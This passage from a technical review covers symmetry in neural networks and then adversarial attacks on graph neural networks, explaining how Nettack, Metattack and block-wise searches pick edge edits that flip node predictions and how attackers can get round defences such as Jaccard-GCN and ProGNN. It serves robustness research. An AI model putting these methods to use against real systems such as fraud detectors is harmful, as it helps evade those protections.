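An exactly symmetric model can still be inaccurate. The four original predictions have a mean squared error of 3.5, and averaging them reduces it to (10 − 9)² = 1. Canonicalisation also gives 1 if the first orientation is the standard one, but 9 if the fourth is. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) found that small equivariant networks that predict how objects move can also be consistent across orientations but inaccurate. After training on a limited range of orientations, an equivariant network had the same error in the worst unseen orientation as in the seen ones. For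 an ordinary network without augmentation, the worst error was typically 13 to 17 times the error on seen orientations. Augmentation over the whole group reduced this ratio to 1.06–1.46. But on the three-dimensional task, the equivariant network's squared error was still 43 per cent of the error from predicting no movement, and it fitted the seen orientations no better than the ordinary network did.

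Unlike the exact methods, augmentation can use transformations that do not form a group, such as small rotations of handwritten digits. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derived a bound on the gap between training and test error that depends on how far the transformations can move an input. Larger movements make the model depend less on individual training examples but take the training data further from the real data, so moderate movements give the best balance.

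Networks trained on augmented data can also come closer to exact symmetry without new layers. If many networks start from independent random weights and train on fully augmented data, their average output approaches exact equivariance as more networks are added. Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, instead averaged the weights that one network passes through near the end of training. They proved that, for very wide networks, this reduces the symmetry-breaking part of the loss by more than the general gain in accuracy would explain, and they found the same effect in experiments on images and molecules.

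### What theory predicts about the saving

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) calculated how much error averaging over the orbit removes in linear regression. Suppose that d inputs follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and that the labels of n training examples contain noise of variance σ². If the true function is invariant, and an invariant linear function has r free weights, averaging lowers the expected squared error by

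σ²(d − r)/(n − d − 1).

For four pixels on a ring, an invariant linear function depends only on their sum, so d = 4 and r = 1. With 25 examples and σ² = 1, ordinary regression has an expected error of 4/20 = 0.20 on top of the noise, and averaging removes 3/20 = 0.15. The remaining 0.05 is a quarter of the original error, consistent with the rule that a group of four makes each example as useful as about four.

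Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) derived the saving for kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Its error shrinks roughly as

(V/n)^(2s/(2s + d)),

where s measures the smoothness of the true function, and d and V are the dimension and volume of the space that is left after merging each orbit into one point. A finite group divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. A continuous group lowers d and so improves the exponent. Rotations of a sphere about one axis, for example, merge each circle of latitude into a point, which reduces d from 2 to 1. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so a thousand times as much data divides the error by about 250 instead of 100.

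In a large molecule, the gain in the exponent should be tiny. Fifty atoms have 150 coordinates, and rotations and translations remove only six of them. Under the formula, an exponent of 0.50 without the symmetry would rise to 0.51 with it.

These results assume that the symmetry is exact and that the data cover all of each orbit. If every image in training and in use is upright, errors on other orientations don't matter, so building in rotation symmetry helps less. The theorems also apply only to linear and kernel methods, not to deep networks with trained features.

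*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested the prediction on small trained networks. The inputs were points in the plane, and a point at angle θ was labelled "yes" if cos(nθ) was positive. Rotating a point by 360/n degrees therefore left its label unchanged. Adly varied n from 1 to 12 and recorded how many examples each network needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy. On logarithmic scales, the saving in examples from built-in symmetry grew with n at a slope of 1.28, while the predicted slope was 1. But the wider of two confidence intervals for the slope ran from −0.63 to 1.72, so the experiment does not establish that the saving grew with n.

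Adly's result for the wrong symmetry group is clearer. A network that averaged over rotations of 0.7 times the correct angle did worse than a network with no constraint. With n = 4, the network averages a point at angle 0 with points at 63, 126 and 189 degrees, and the correct labels for these four points are yes, no, no and yes.

Adly also trained an ordinary network on all n rotated copies of each input, averaging its outputs in the loss. When this network ran only once per input at test time, it failed to reach 80 per cent accuracy in settings where the network with built-in symmetry did. When its outputs were also averaged at test time, it matched the built-in network exactly after every pass through the data. The match is weak evidence about augmentation in general, because a network that averages in both training and testing performs the same computation as the built-in one.

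### Two scaling studies that disagree

An advantage on a small dataset may disappear in a larger training run. Researchers study this by fitting a *power law*,

L = F/C^γ,

where L is the test error, C is the number of operations used in training, and F and γ are constants. If two designs have the same exponent γ, the ratio of their errors stays the same as compute grows. If one has a larger exponent, it gains on the other with every increase.

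*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that was equivariant under rotations, translations and reflections. Each network received the meshes of three to ten rigid objects at two moments in a simulated collision and predicted the objects' positions at the next. Both treated the mesh faces as an unordered set and moved each object rigidly, which kept the networks similar in other respects.

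For compute budgets C between 10^16 and 10^19 operations, the fitted errors were 1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one. At 10^18 operations, these give about 0.000015 and 0.000008. The confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap, so the study found no clear difference in how quickly error falls as compute grows, but the equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary one's throughout this range.

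Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the compute budget at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct training data. On small datasets, which the networks passed through thousands of times, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one without augmentation, but equally well with it. When there was enough data to train in a single pass, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still performed better.

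Whether that advantage saves time depends on the hardware. Counting operations ignores how efficiently a processor performs them, and Brehmer and colleagues found that training times for two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten. With an exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times the compute to halve its error, so a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the equivariant transformer's advantage.

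Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied four interatomic potentials and reached a different conclusion. The table gives the exponents they fitted and how much more compute each implies is needed to halve the error.

| Network | Geometric information | Exponent γ | Compute to halve the error | Largest model (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Relative positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | × 132 | 79.0 million |
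| EGNN | Distances and arrows | 0.173 | × 55 | 63.0 million |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, angles and dihedral angles | 0.255 | × 15 | 8.3 million |
| eSEN | Spherical tensors | 0.403 | × 5.6 | 3.7 million |

On these figures, the gap between eSEN and the plain network widens as compute grows. The result does not depend on counting operations, because the slopes still improved from the plain network to the more elaborate ones when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours of training on identical processors. The same pattern held in a smaller test with more varied chemistry, including metal complexes and biomolecules.

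The simpler ways of adding symmetry did not improve the plain network's exponent. A penalty based on five rotated copies left it unchanged and made each training step use six times as much compute. At a fixed compute budget, that increase alone raises the error by about 29 per cent. Test-time averaging gave a small improvement that had levelled off by about 32 rotations. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on one per cent of the data for 100 passes, the plain network overfitted without augmentation. With augmentation, its exponent returned to about 0.14, but eSEN's advantage still grew with compute.

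### Why the two studies differ

Each study also fitted how quickly the error falls with the number of weights (an exponent α) and with the amount of data (β). If the designer splits the budget between them in the best way, the exponent for compute is

γ = αβ/(α + β).

Built-in symmetry was associated with a larger β in both studies. In the collision study, β was 0.73 for Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant transformer and 0.38 for the ordinary one. In the molecular study, it was 0.75 for eSEN and 0.31 for the plain message-passing network. With built-in symmetry, α was higher in the molecular study (0.82 versus 0.28) but lower in the collision study (0.35 versus 0.91). The differences in α and β reinforced each other for molecules and roughly cancelled for collisions.

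Brehmer and colleagues suggest a reason for the low α, though they did not test it. Their equivariant transformer can represent free flight and gravity with very few weights, so even a small model does well. Reducing the error further requires detecting collisions precisely, and the geometric features help less with that.

The two studies also compared different networks. Brehmer and colleagues compared two similar transformers, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's four designs differ in depth, in the distance within which atoms count as neighbours, and in which arrangements of atoms they can distinguish. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Adding symmetry to a plain network accounts for much less of the spread than adding detailed angular information to a symmetric one. A test within eSEN supports this, since raising the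 highest degree of its tensors from 2 to 4 improved the exponent even though both versions were equivariant. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study is therefore better evidence for rich equivariant features than for symmetry alone.

This may also explain the conflict with the theory, which predicts that removing a few dimensions should barely change the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that rotations have only three dimensions, while a molecule of n atoms has about 3n, and conclude that the result needs a new explanation.

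Neither study shows what happens in the largest models. Brehmer and colleagues used one task and stopped at 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained each model on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, so their largest eSEN has only 3.7 million weights. They also did not test canonicalisation or pre-training a network to remove random displacements from atoms.

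### Strong models without built-in symmetry

Some of the best-known models of molecules have no rotational symmetry built into their layers. AlphaFold 3 (Abramson and colleagues, 2024), which predicts the joint structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them, dropped the equivariant module that AlphaFold 2 used to place atoms. It generates the atoms' coordinates directly, by removing noise in steps, and learns to handle orientation from randomly rotated and shifted examples. Yuyang Wang and colleagues (2023) also left equivariance out of a model that generates conformers, the shapes a flexible molecule can take. According to Brehmer and colleagues, both groups found no benefit in equivariant architectures.

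These models make accurate predictions without equivariant layers, but an equivariant model with the same data, compute and engineering effort might have performed better or worse. The scaling studies tried to measure that difference.

The Orb potentials are closer to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's subject. Neumann and colleagues (2024) built the first one without rotational equivariance and pre-trained it by denoising. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say their results are not directly comparable with Orb's, because Orb splits its compute between pre-training and fine-tuning. They also tried a symmetry penalty similar to one that Rhodes and colleagues (2025) used for a later Orb model, but could not train their network stably with it.

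The evidence on plain transformers is mixed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained one on atomic coordinates, and its error soon stopped falling. But Kreiman and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, trained a standard transformer on coordinates from the same collection of molecules and reported errors competitive with an equivariant network's at equal training compute. The first result therefore doesn't show that plain transformers cannot learn the task.

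Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025), in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, compared how well an augmented convolutional network and an equivariant one generated new molecules from a starting molecule. The augmented network's molecules were more often chemically stable (72 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the equivariant network) but less often distinct (57 per cent, compared with 95 per cent). The comparison does not isolate the effect of symmetry, because the augmented network had 111 million weights and the equivariant one had 0.5 million. The sizes differed because the equivariant network was so slow for its size, taking 90 minutes for one pass through the data while the augmented network took two hours.

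Augmentation made the large network's behaviour nearly symmetric. Rotating the starting molecule lowered the share of stable results only from 72 to 71 per cent, compared with a drop from 66 to 61 per cent without augmentation. But the network's internal representations of rotated copies of a molecule were quite different. Nowara and colleagues suggest that the network learns separate versions of the same rule for different orientations, which may be why it needs more weights.

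Gerhartz and colleagues compared their LoCaFormer with augmented versions that had no local frames. The augmented networks had lower errors on the smallest training sets, but the versions with built-in symmetry improved faster as the data grew. This contradicts the claim, often made, that built-in symmetry matters most when data are scarce. They note that earlier work with a different architecture and dataset had found the same pattern.

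A test on turbulence favoured equivariance. Simulations of turbulent flow use a coarse grid and must estimate the effect of eddies too small to appear on it. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to make these estimates. The grid has only 24 rotational symmetries, so augmentation could include them all. The equivariant convolutional network still gave the best estimates on every test, including on flow at a Reynolds number about five times higher (meaning more turbulent flow), with about half the weights of the ordinary one. Networks that received data from a single point, whether or not they had symmetry built in, did no better than a formula from 1979. McConkey and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences between networks could be due to chance.

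### How canonicalisation can jump

Canonicalisation avoids both special layers and repeated runs, but it can turn a tiny change in the input into a large one. A common method rotates a set of points so that the direction in which they vary most lies along the horizontal axis. Suppose there are four points at (±1.421, 0) and (0, ±1.414). Their variance is 1.01 along the horizontal axis and 1.00 along the vertical one, so the method leaves them where they are. Moving the first two points inwards by 0.014 each reduces the horizontal variance to 0.99. The points now vary most vertically, so the method rotates the whole set by 90 degrees. In the method's output, the point that started at (1.421, 0) has moved by about 2, some 140 times as far as it moved in the input.

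Nothing in the design of the ordinary network that follows this step makes it treat the two poses alike. If it returns 8 for one and 11 for the other, the complete model's output jumps from 8 to 11 when the input changes by less than most measurement errors. The model is still exactly invariant, because rotating either input doesn't change its output. In an interatomic potential, the jump would cause the same problem as a sharp cut-off. An adversary could also search for inputs near a jump.

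A better rule for choosing the pose helps only in some cases. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that for several common groups, no choice of standard pose is continuous everywhere. They instead average over several poses with weights that change smoothly. In the example, the weights might be 0.55 and 0.45 before the points move and 0.45 and 0.55 after. The output then changes from 9.35 to 9.65 instead of from 8 to 11. This takes more than one run of the network, but usually far fewer than averaging over the whole group.

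A designer can check for the problem by adding noise at the level expected in use and recording how often the pose changes abruptly. Nearly equal variances are a warning sign, and round or highly symmetrical objects are the most likely to have them.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends first on whether the symmetry is exact and holds for the whole group. If only small transformations leave the answer unchanged, or the symmetry is doubtful, the designer should augment the training data with just the transformations that occur. Adly's wrong-group result shows the risk of enforcing symmetry beyond those transformations.

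If the symmetry is exact and the application needs exactly symmetric outputs, the choice depends mostly on the size of the group and how much compute each run takes. For a small finite group, such as the four quarter turns, test-time averaging with a network trained on augmented data is enough if there is compute for several runs per input. For continuous rotations, equivariant layers are the safer choice. Canonicalisation suits data in which nearly every input has a clear standard pose, or models that can average over several poses.

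If approximate symmetry is acceptable, the designer should start with an augmented ordinary network and measure how much of its error comes from variation over the orbit. If that share is large, test-time averaging will help. Equivariant layers may still help when it is small, since averaging barely improved Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's plain network while the equivariant network eSEN did much better. To find out, the designer should train both designs at three budgets, each about ten times the last, tuning each design separately and measuring real training time. Equivariant layers are worth building if they are ahead at the largest budget and their lead is steady or growing. If the lead is shrinking and the planned training run is much larger, augmentation is the better choice.

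## Attacking a graph network to measure its robustness

Built-in symmetry does not limit how much a graph network's prediction can change when someone adds or deletes an edge. Researchers measure this sensitivity by attacking the network. They search for the most harmful edits within a set limit, called the perturbation budget, and count how many predictions change. The count depends so much on the rules of the attack that two tests of the same network can give different results.

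### The rules of a test

Most of this research concerns *node classification*, where a network learns from the labelled nodes of a large graph and predicts the labels of the rest. In Cora, for example, the nodes are papers and the labels are their topics.

A robustness test can edit the graph after training (evasion) or before it (poisoning). In node classification, the unlabelled nodes are usually part of the graph during training, so an edit to one of them also changes the training data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) therefore regarded poisoning as the more realistic test and retrained the network on the edited graph after each attack.

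A *targeted* attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a *global* attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph. A targeted attack can be *direct*, editing the target's own edges and features, or it can work through *influencers*, editing only other nodes so that message passing carries the effect to the target.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and the labels, and a black-box attacker knows neither. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the weights. Grey-box attackers usually train a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the real network, and find edits that fool it. The attack succeeds if the same edits also fool the real network.

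An attacker may change edges, change features (such as the words in a paper's abstract) or add new nodes (such as fake accounts). Budgets are hard to compare because they are set in different ways. Zügner and colleagues allowed d + 2 edits for a target with d neighbours, other tests allow the same small number for every target, and the budget for a global attack is often a few per cent of the number of edges in the graph.

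### What one false edge can do

Suppose a node takes the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values, and the network assigns it to class A if the mean is positive and class B if it is negative. All the genuine values are +1, and the attacker adds one neighbour with the value −4.

| Genuine neighbours | Mean before | Mean after | Class after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (3 − 4)/4 = −0.25 | B |
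| 10 | 1 | (11 − 4)/12 = 0.58 | A |

The same edit flips the node with two neighbours but not the one with ten. Flipping that node takes three such edges, which bring the mean to (11 − 12)/14 = −0.07. Low-degree nodes (those with few neighbours) are therefore easier to flip when the attacker has the same budget for every node. A budget that grows with the number of neighbours removes most of this difference.

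### Searching for harmful edits

Let Z_c be the probability that the network gives to class c for the target, and let c₀ be the target's original class. Zügner and colleagues look for the edited graph, with adjacency matrix A′ and features X′, that maximises

max_(c ≠ c₀) ln Z_c − ln Z_(c₀)

within the budget. A positive value means that the network now prefers a wrong class. In an evasion attack, the weights stay as they were. In a poisoning attack, they are the weights that minimise the training loss on the edited graph, so an attacker who wants to judge one candidate exactly has to train the network again.

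Even with fixed weights, there are too many combinations of edits to try. Attacks on image networks avoid this search by following the gradient, which works because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount. But an edge is either present or absent. The gradient describes the effect of adding a tiny fraction of an edge, which may differ greatly from the effect of adding a whole one.

For example, suppose a node has the value 1 and its neighbours have the values 1 and 4, so the mean of all three is 2. An attacker wants to lower that mean. Adding a neighbour with the value −1 lowers it by 0.75, to 1.25, while deleting the neighbour with the value 4 lowers it by 1, to 1. But the gradient predicts a drop of 1 for the addition and 0.67 for the deletion, so an attacker who relies on it picks the less effective edit. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients often predicted the real change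 poorly and sometimes had the wrong sign.

**Greedy search.** Their attack, Nettack, calculates the effect of each whole edit instead:

1. Train a surrogate on the original graph. It is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity between the layers, so its class scores are simply Ã²XW.
2. For every permitted edit, calculate the target's new scores. One edit changes few of the relevant entries of Ã², so the program updates only those.
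3. Make the edit that helps the attacker most, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Nettack permits an edit only if it barely changes the distribution of neighbour counts in the graph and adds no word that rarely occurs with the others in the abstract. Without the rule about words, it added out-of-place words such as "david" to abstracts on neural networks. The search picks the best edit at each step, which is fast but may miss the best combination of edits.

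On a version of Cora, direct attacks with d + 2 edits reduced the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90 to 1 per cent. Connecting the targets to random nodes of other classes reduced it only to 61 per cent. The edits also worked on models unlike the surrogate. For DeepWalk, which learns from random walks and ignores node features, the share fell from 82 to 2 per cent.

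Nettack chooses its edits as if the network's weights were fixed. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which accounts for how the edits affect training. It treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure and calculates how the attacker's objective after training depends on each entry. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards a number *a* in the data. The weight is 0.5*a* after one step and 0.75*a* after two, so the attacker can calculate that raising *a* by 0.1 raises the weight after two steps by 0.075, without training again. Metattack does the same calculation for all the weights and possible edges, then uses the gradients to choose which edges to add or remove.

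According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the global poisoning attack Metattack raised the error on the citation graph Citeseer to over 30 per cent by changing 5 per cent of the edges. The attack caused only part of that error, because a network also makes some errors on the unedited graph. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies the same meta-learning approach to networks that predict missing edges.

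**Relaxed gradient descent**, also known as PGD (projected gradient descent), gives every possible edit a strength between 0 and 1 during the search. Each round adjusts all the strengths with a gradient step, then reduces them until their total fits the budget. With a budget of one edit, strengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. At the end, the attack treats the strengths as probabilities and draws whole edits from them. Because all the strengths can keep changing, the search can revise an early choice, which a greedy search cannot. But it must store a strength for every pair of nodes, and a graph of 169,343 nodes has about 14.3 billion pairs.

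**Block-wise search.** PR-BCD, which Geisler and colleagues published in 2021, applies the same relaxation to one random block of node pairs at a time. It keeps the promising pairs, replaces the others with new random ones, and repeats. Its memory use depends on the block size instead of the number of pairs in the graph, but it may never examine the most harmful edit.

### A benchmark with common rules

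The papers that introduced these attacks used different data splits, targets and network settings, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested six published attacks and a simple baseline under the same rules. The study took 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were used to choose settings for the networks, including the surrogates.

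For each of the five random splits on the smaller graphs, they chose the settings by accuracy on unedited data, as a practitioner would. They then trained the network three times. Each run had 50 targets that the network had classified correctly: ten with the most neighbours, ten with the fewest, ten with the most confident predictions, ten with the least confident and ten chosen at random. Each success rate on these graphs is therefore an average over 750 attacks. The grey-box attacker used the same surrogate for a given attack, whatever the real network was.

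The baseline needs no surrogate model. It randomly either adds an edge between the target and a well-connected node from a random sample or removes the target's edge to a neighbour whose surroundings have large feature values.

The table gives the percentage of targets for which a single edit made an undefended GCN predict the wrong class. Squirrel is a heterophilous graph of Wikipedia pages. PubMed has 19,717 nodes and Cora has 2,708. The last two columns give the time taken to attack 50 targets. FGA follows the plain gradient, SGA searches a small part of the graph around the target, and GOttack limits its search to nodes in certain structural positions.

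| Attack | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Squirrel, evasion | Seconds, Cora | Seconds, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.2 | 15.5 | 24.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 52.0 | 17 | 18 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 0.4 | 14 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 8 | 154 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 47.7 | 111 | 4,115 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 1.9 | 20 | 424 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 159 | 174 |

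On Cora, the published attacks were about twice as effective as the baseline and performed similarly to one another. FGA came within five points of the best evasion attack in a tiny fraction of the time, even though gradients are unreliable for predicting the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. With more edits, from two to five, Nettack was the best evasion attack in 36 of 48 settings on the three citation graphs. With five edits, attacks on Cora and Citeseer reached success rates of around 70 per cent.

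Nettack nearly failed on Squirrel, where PR-BCD and FGA did best. An attack's rank on citation graphs therefore poorly predicts its rank on graphs with heterophily. Success also depended on the network attacked. Across the citation graphs and all five budgets, Nettack's poisoning attacks misled GraphSAGE on 48 per cent of targets and the other undefended networks on 53 to 57 per cent.

On a larger citation graph of 169,343 nodes, only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit that Ngo and colleagues set. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. FGA's full adjacency matrix alone would take more than 100 gigabytes. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target for a single edit, or about 17 hours for 50 targets. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) had noted that Nettack was too slow for large graphs.

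With one edit on this graph, SGA misled the GCN on 37 per cent of targets, PR-BCD on 23 per cent and the baseline on 16 per cent. With five edits, the figures were 59, 39 and 37 per cent, so PR-BCD was hardly better than the baseline, although it was designed for large graphs. These results come from one data split, so they are less certain than those for Cora.

### Networks with defences

Ngo and colleagues also attacked nine networks designed to resist edits. GNNGuard compares the features of neighbouring nodes, gives less weight to edges between dissimilar ones and removes the least plausible edges. RUNG similarly weakens or cuts edges between nodes whose features differ greatly. RobustGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain neighbours, while NoisyGNN modifies training. The table shows the average success rate of all seven attacks, including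 the baseline, for evasion with one edit. Chameleon is another graph of Wikipedia pages with heterophily.

| Network | Cora | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 26.7 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| RobustGCN | 26.8 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 16.1 | 57.4 | 45.9 |

GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation graphs, where neighbours tend to be similar, so a false edge is easy to detect. RobustGCN gave no protection there, and NoisyGNN was more vulnerable than the undefended GCN on the two Wikipedia graphs.

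GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon is misleading. Genuine neighbours on that graph are so dissimilar that GNNGuard deleted every edge, and false edges cannot affect a network that uses none. Its accuracy may be poor, but the attack's success rate does not show this because the attack targets only correctly classified nodes. A designer who sees a rate near zero should check the accuracy on unedited data and how many edges the defence kept.

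RUNG's rates on Squirrel and Chameleon are low only under evasion. When the edits came before training, the average rate rose from 1.7 to 13.6 per cent on Squirrel and from 1.3 to 12.3 per cent on Chameleon.

The baseline did surprisingly well against defended networks. On the citation graphs, it had the highest success rate of the seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion settings. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the defences are built to handle the kinds of edits that optimised attacks make, and miss simpler ones. The optimised attacks were not designed to beat these defences, so low success rates here are weak evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker who knew how it worked.

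### How the choice of targets changes the result

Many earlier tests chose targets the way Zügner and colleagues did, using ten nodes with the most confident correct predictions, ten with the least confident and twenty random ones. Most nodes in a citation graph have few neighbours, so this rule selects few well-connected ones. When Ngo and colleagues included the number of neighbours among their criteria, attack success rates fell by an average of 7 percentage points on Cora and 15 on PubMed. The success rate of PR-BCD with three edits against a GCN on PubMed fell by 26 points.

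Changing one edge usually affects a node less when it has many neighbours, because the change is diluted among its other edges. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks misled undefended networks on an average of 88 per cent of targets with one neighbour, 61 per cent of those with five and 6 per cent of those with 14. (The decline was uneven, with 47 per cent at 12 neighbours.) For the same attacks and networks, the overall rate would be 47 per cent if half the targets had one neighbour and half had 14, but 80 per cent if nine in ten had one neighbour and the rest had 14. A single average is therefore a poor guide to results on a graph with a different mix of nodes, and a test should report the rate for each range of neighbour counts.

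The resistance of well-connected nodes also depends on how many edits the attacker can make. Zügner and colleagues allowed d + 2 edits against a target with d neighbours, so a node with 100 neighbours could face 102 edits. Under this limit, the network correctly classified only 5 per cent of targets with 100 or more neighbours, compared with 0.3 per cent of those with one to five.

A network's settings also affect how robust it appears. Ngo and colleagues compared networks whose settings they tuned on clean data with networks that used fixed settings. Tuning changed the attacks' success rates by −16 to +19 points, which is larger than most of the differences between attacks on Cora.

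### Whether an attacker could make the edits

Direct attacks assume that the attacker can add and delete the target's edges at will. This is hard in a citation network, because a published paper's citations are fixed. It is easier on a social network, where an attacker can create accounts and follow others but cannot remove other people's connections.

Zügner and colleagues restricted the attacker in two ways. In influencer attacks, where the attacker could edit only five of the target's neighbours, the GCN still classified 67 per cent of targets correctly on Cora, compared with 1 per cent under direct attack. When part of the graph was hidden, direct attacks remained effective even if the attacker saw only the tenth nearest the target, but influencer attacks needed about three quarters of the graph. An attacker who can neither edit the target nor see most of the graph is therefore much less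 dangerous than one who can do both.

In fraud detection, one of the application areas in Bahi's survey, an attacker would face further limits. In a graph of payments, a fraudster can add edges by opening accounts and moving money between them, but cannot delete the bank's record of past payments. Each new edge costs money and may attract attention, and the fraudster rarely knows which accounts the bank has labelled as fraudulent. A more realistic test would forbid deletions, restrict new edges to accounts the attacker controls, and set the budget in money or time rather than only the number of edits.

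### Whether an edit changes the right answer

An attack shows a fault only if the original label is still correct after the edits. People can check this by looking at an image, but not by looking at a large graph. Rules such as Nettack's limit on changes to neighbour counts do not guarantee it either. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that replacing the edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b leaves every node with the same number of neighbours, so repeating this can rewire the entire graph within that limit.

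They studied the problem on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, whose labels, features and edges were generated by known rules. Each node belongs to one of two classes. Two nodes of the same class are joined with probability 0.63 per cent, and two of different classes with probability 0.15 per cent. They used these rules to calculate each node's most likely class, which they treated as its true label.

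Each edge to a node of class A multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Ignoring features, a node with two neighbours in A has odds of about 18 to 1 for A. If an attacker adds three neighbours from class B, the odds become about 4 to 1 for B. Predicting B is then correct given the evidence, but an ordinary robustness test would count it as a failure.

The table shows the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed when Gosch and colleagues connected them to nodes of the other class. The columns differ in how accurately the best possible classifier could identify a node's class from its features alone.

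| Edges added | Features 68% accurate | Features 93% accurate | Features 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Number of neighbours + 2 | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row uses the same budget as Zügner and colleagues' experiments, so some of the changed predictions counted as Nettack's successes may have been correct for the changed graph. The share is unknown because nobody knows the exact rule that generates the labels in Cora, and Nettack chooses its edits differently. The benchmark's one-edit results are much less exposed to this problem than its five-edit results.

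Gosch and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of failure, both starting from a node that the network classifies correctly. If the edits leave the node's true class unchanged but the network changes its prediction, the edited graph is *adversarial*. If the edits change the true class but the network keeps its old prediction, the network is *over-robust*. An ordinary test detects only the first kind and counts the second as a success, so a network that ignores edges altogether, as GNNGuard did on Chameleon, would get a perfect score.

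Over-robustness is the share of a network's apparent resistance that lies beyond the point where the true class changes. If a network withstands four edits but the true class changes after three, the share is a quarter. On graphs with weak features, which alone gave 59 per cent accuracy, the share for a GCN was 30.3 per cent when the attacker added similar-looking nodes from the other class, and 11.4 per cent under Nettack. Combining the GCN with *label propagation*, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced the first figure to 20.9 per cent without lowering accuracy.

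They also proved that robustness and accuracy need not conflict when a network classifies a newly added node. A network that always predicts the most likely class, before and after any edit, has the best possible accuracy and neither kind of failure. The proof does not show that training can find such a network.

On Cora-ML, a real citation graph, half of the nodes with a single neighbour kept their predicted class after more than ten edits that linked them to papers of one other class. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant nodes are over-robust, but cannot confirm this without knowing the true labels after the edits. On the artificial graphs, accounting for changes in the true class did not affect the ranking of networks under strong attacks, but could change it considerably under weak ones. Comparisons between networks under a strong attack are therefore more trustworthy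 than the attack's success rates.

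## Testing whether a defence works

An *adaptive attack* is designed to get past a particular defence. Its designer knows exactly how the defence works and searches for edits that it fails to counter. Such attacks have shown that many defended networks are barely more robust than undefended ones. None of the optimised attacks in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark was adaptive.

### What each defence relies on

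Some defences clean the graph before passing it to the network. Jaccard-GCN removes every edge between two nodes whose similarity is below a threshold. For papers, the similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two papers with four words each and one in common have a similarity of 1/7 ≈ 0.14, so a threshold of 0.2 removes their edge. This works if false edges join dissimilar nodes, as the edges added by earlier attacks usually did. An attacker who knows the rule can get around it by considering only pairs that pass the threshold.

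SVD-GCN keeps the broad pattern of connections and discards fine detail, on the assumption that false edges belong to the detail. ProGNN learns new edge weights while it trains the network. It penalises weights that stray from the original graph, join dissimilar nodes, connect too many pairs or form too complex a pattern. An attacker can add the same penalties to the search for harmful edits, which then favours edits that ProGNN is unlikely to undo.

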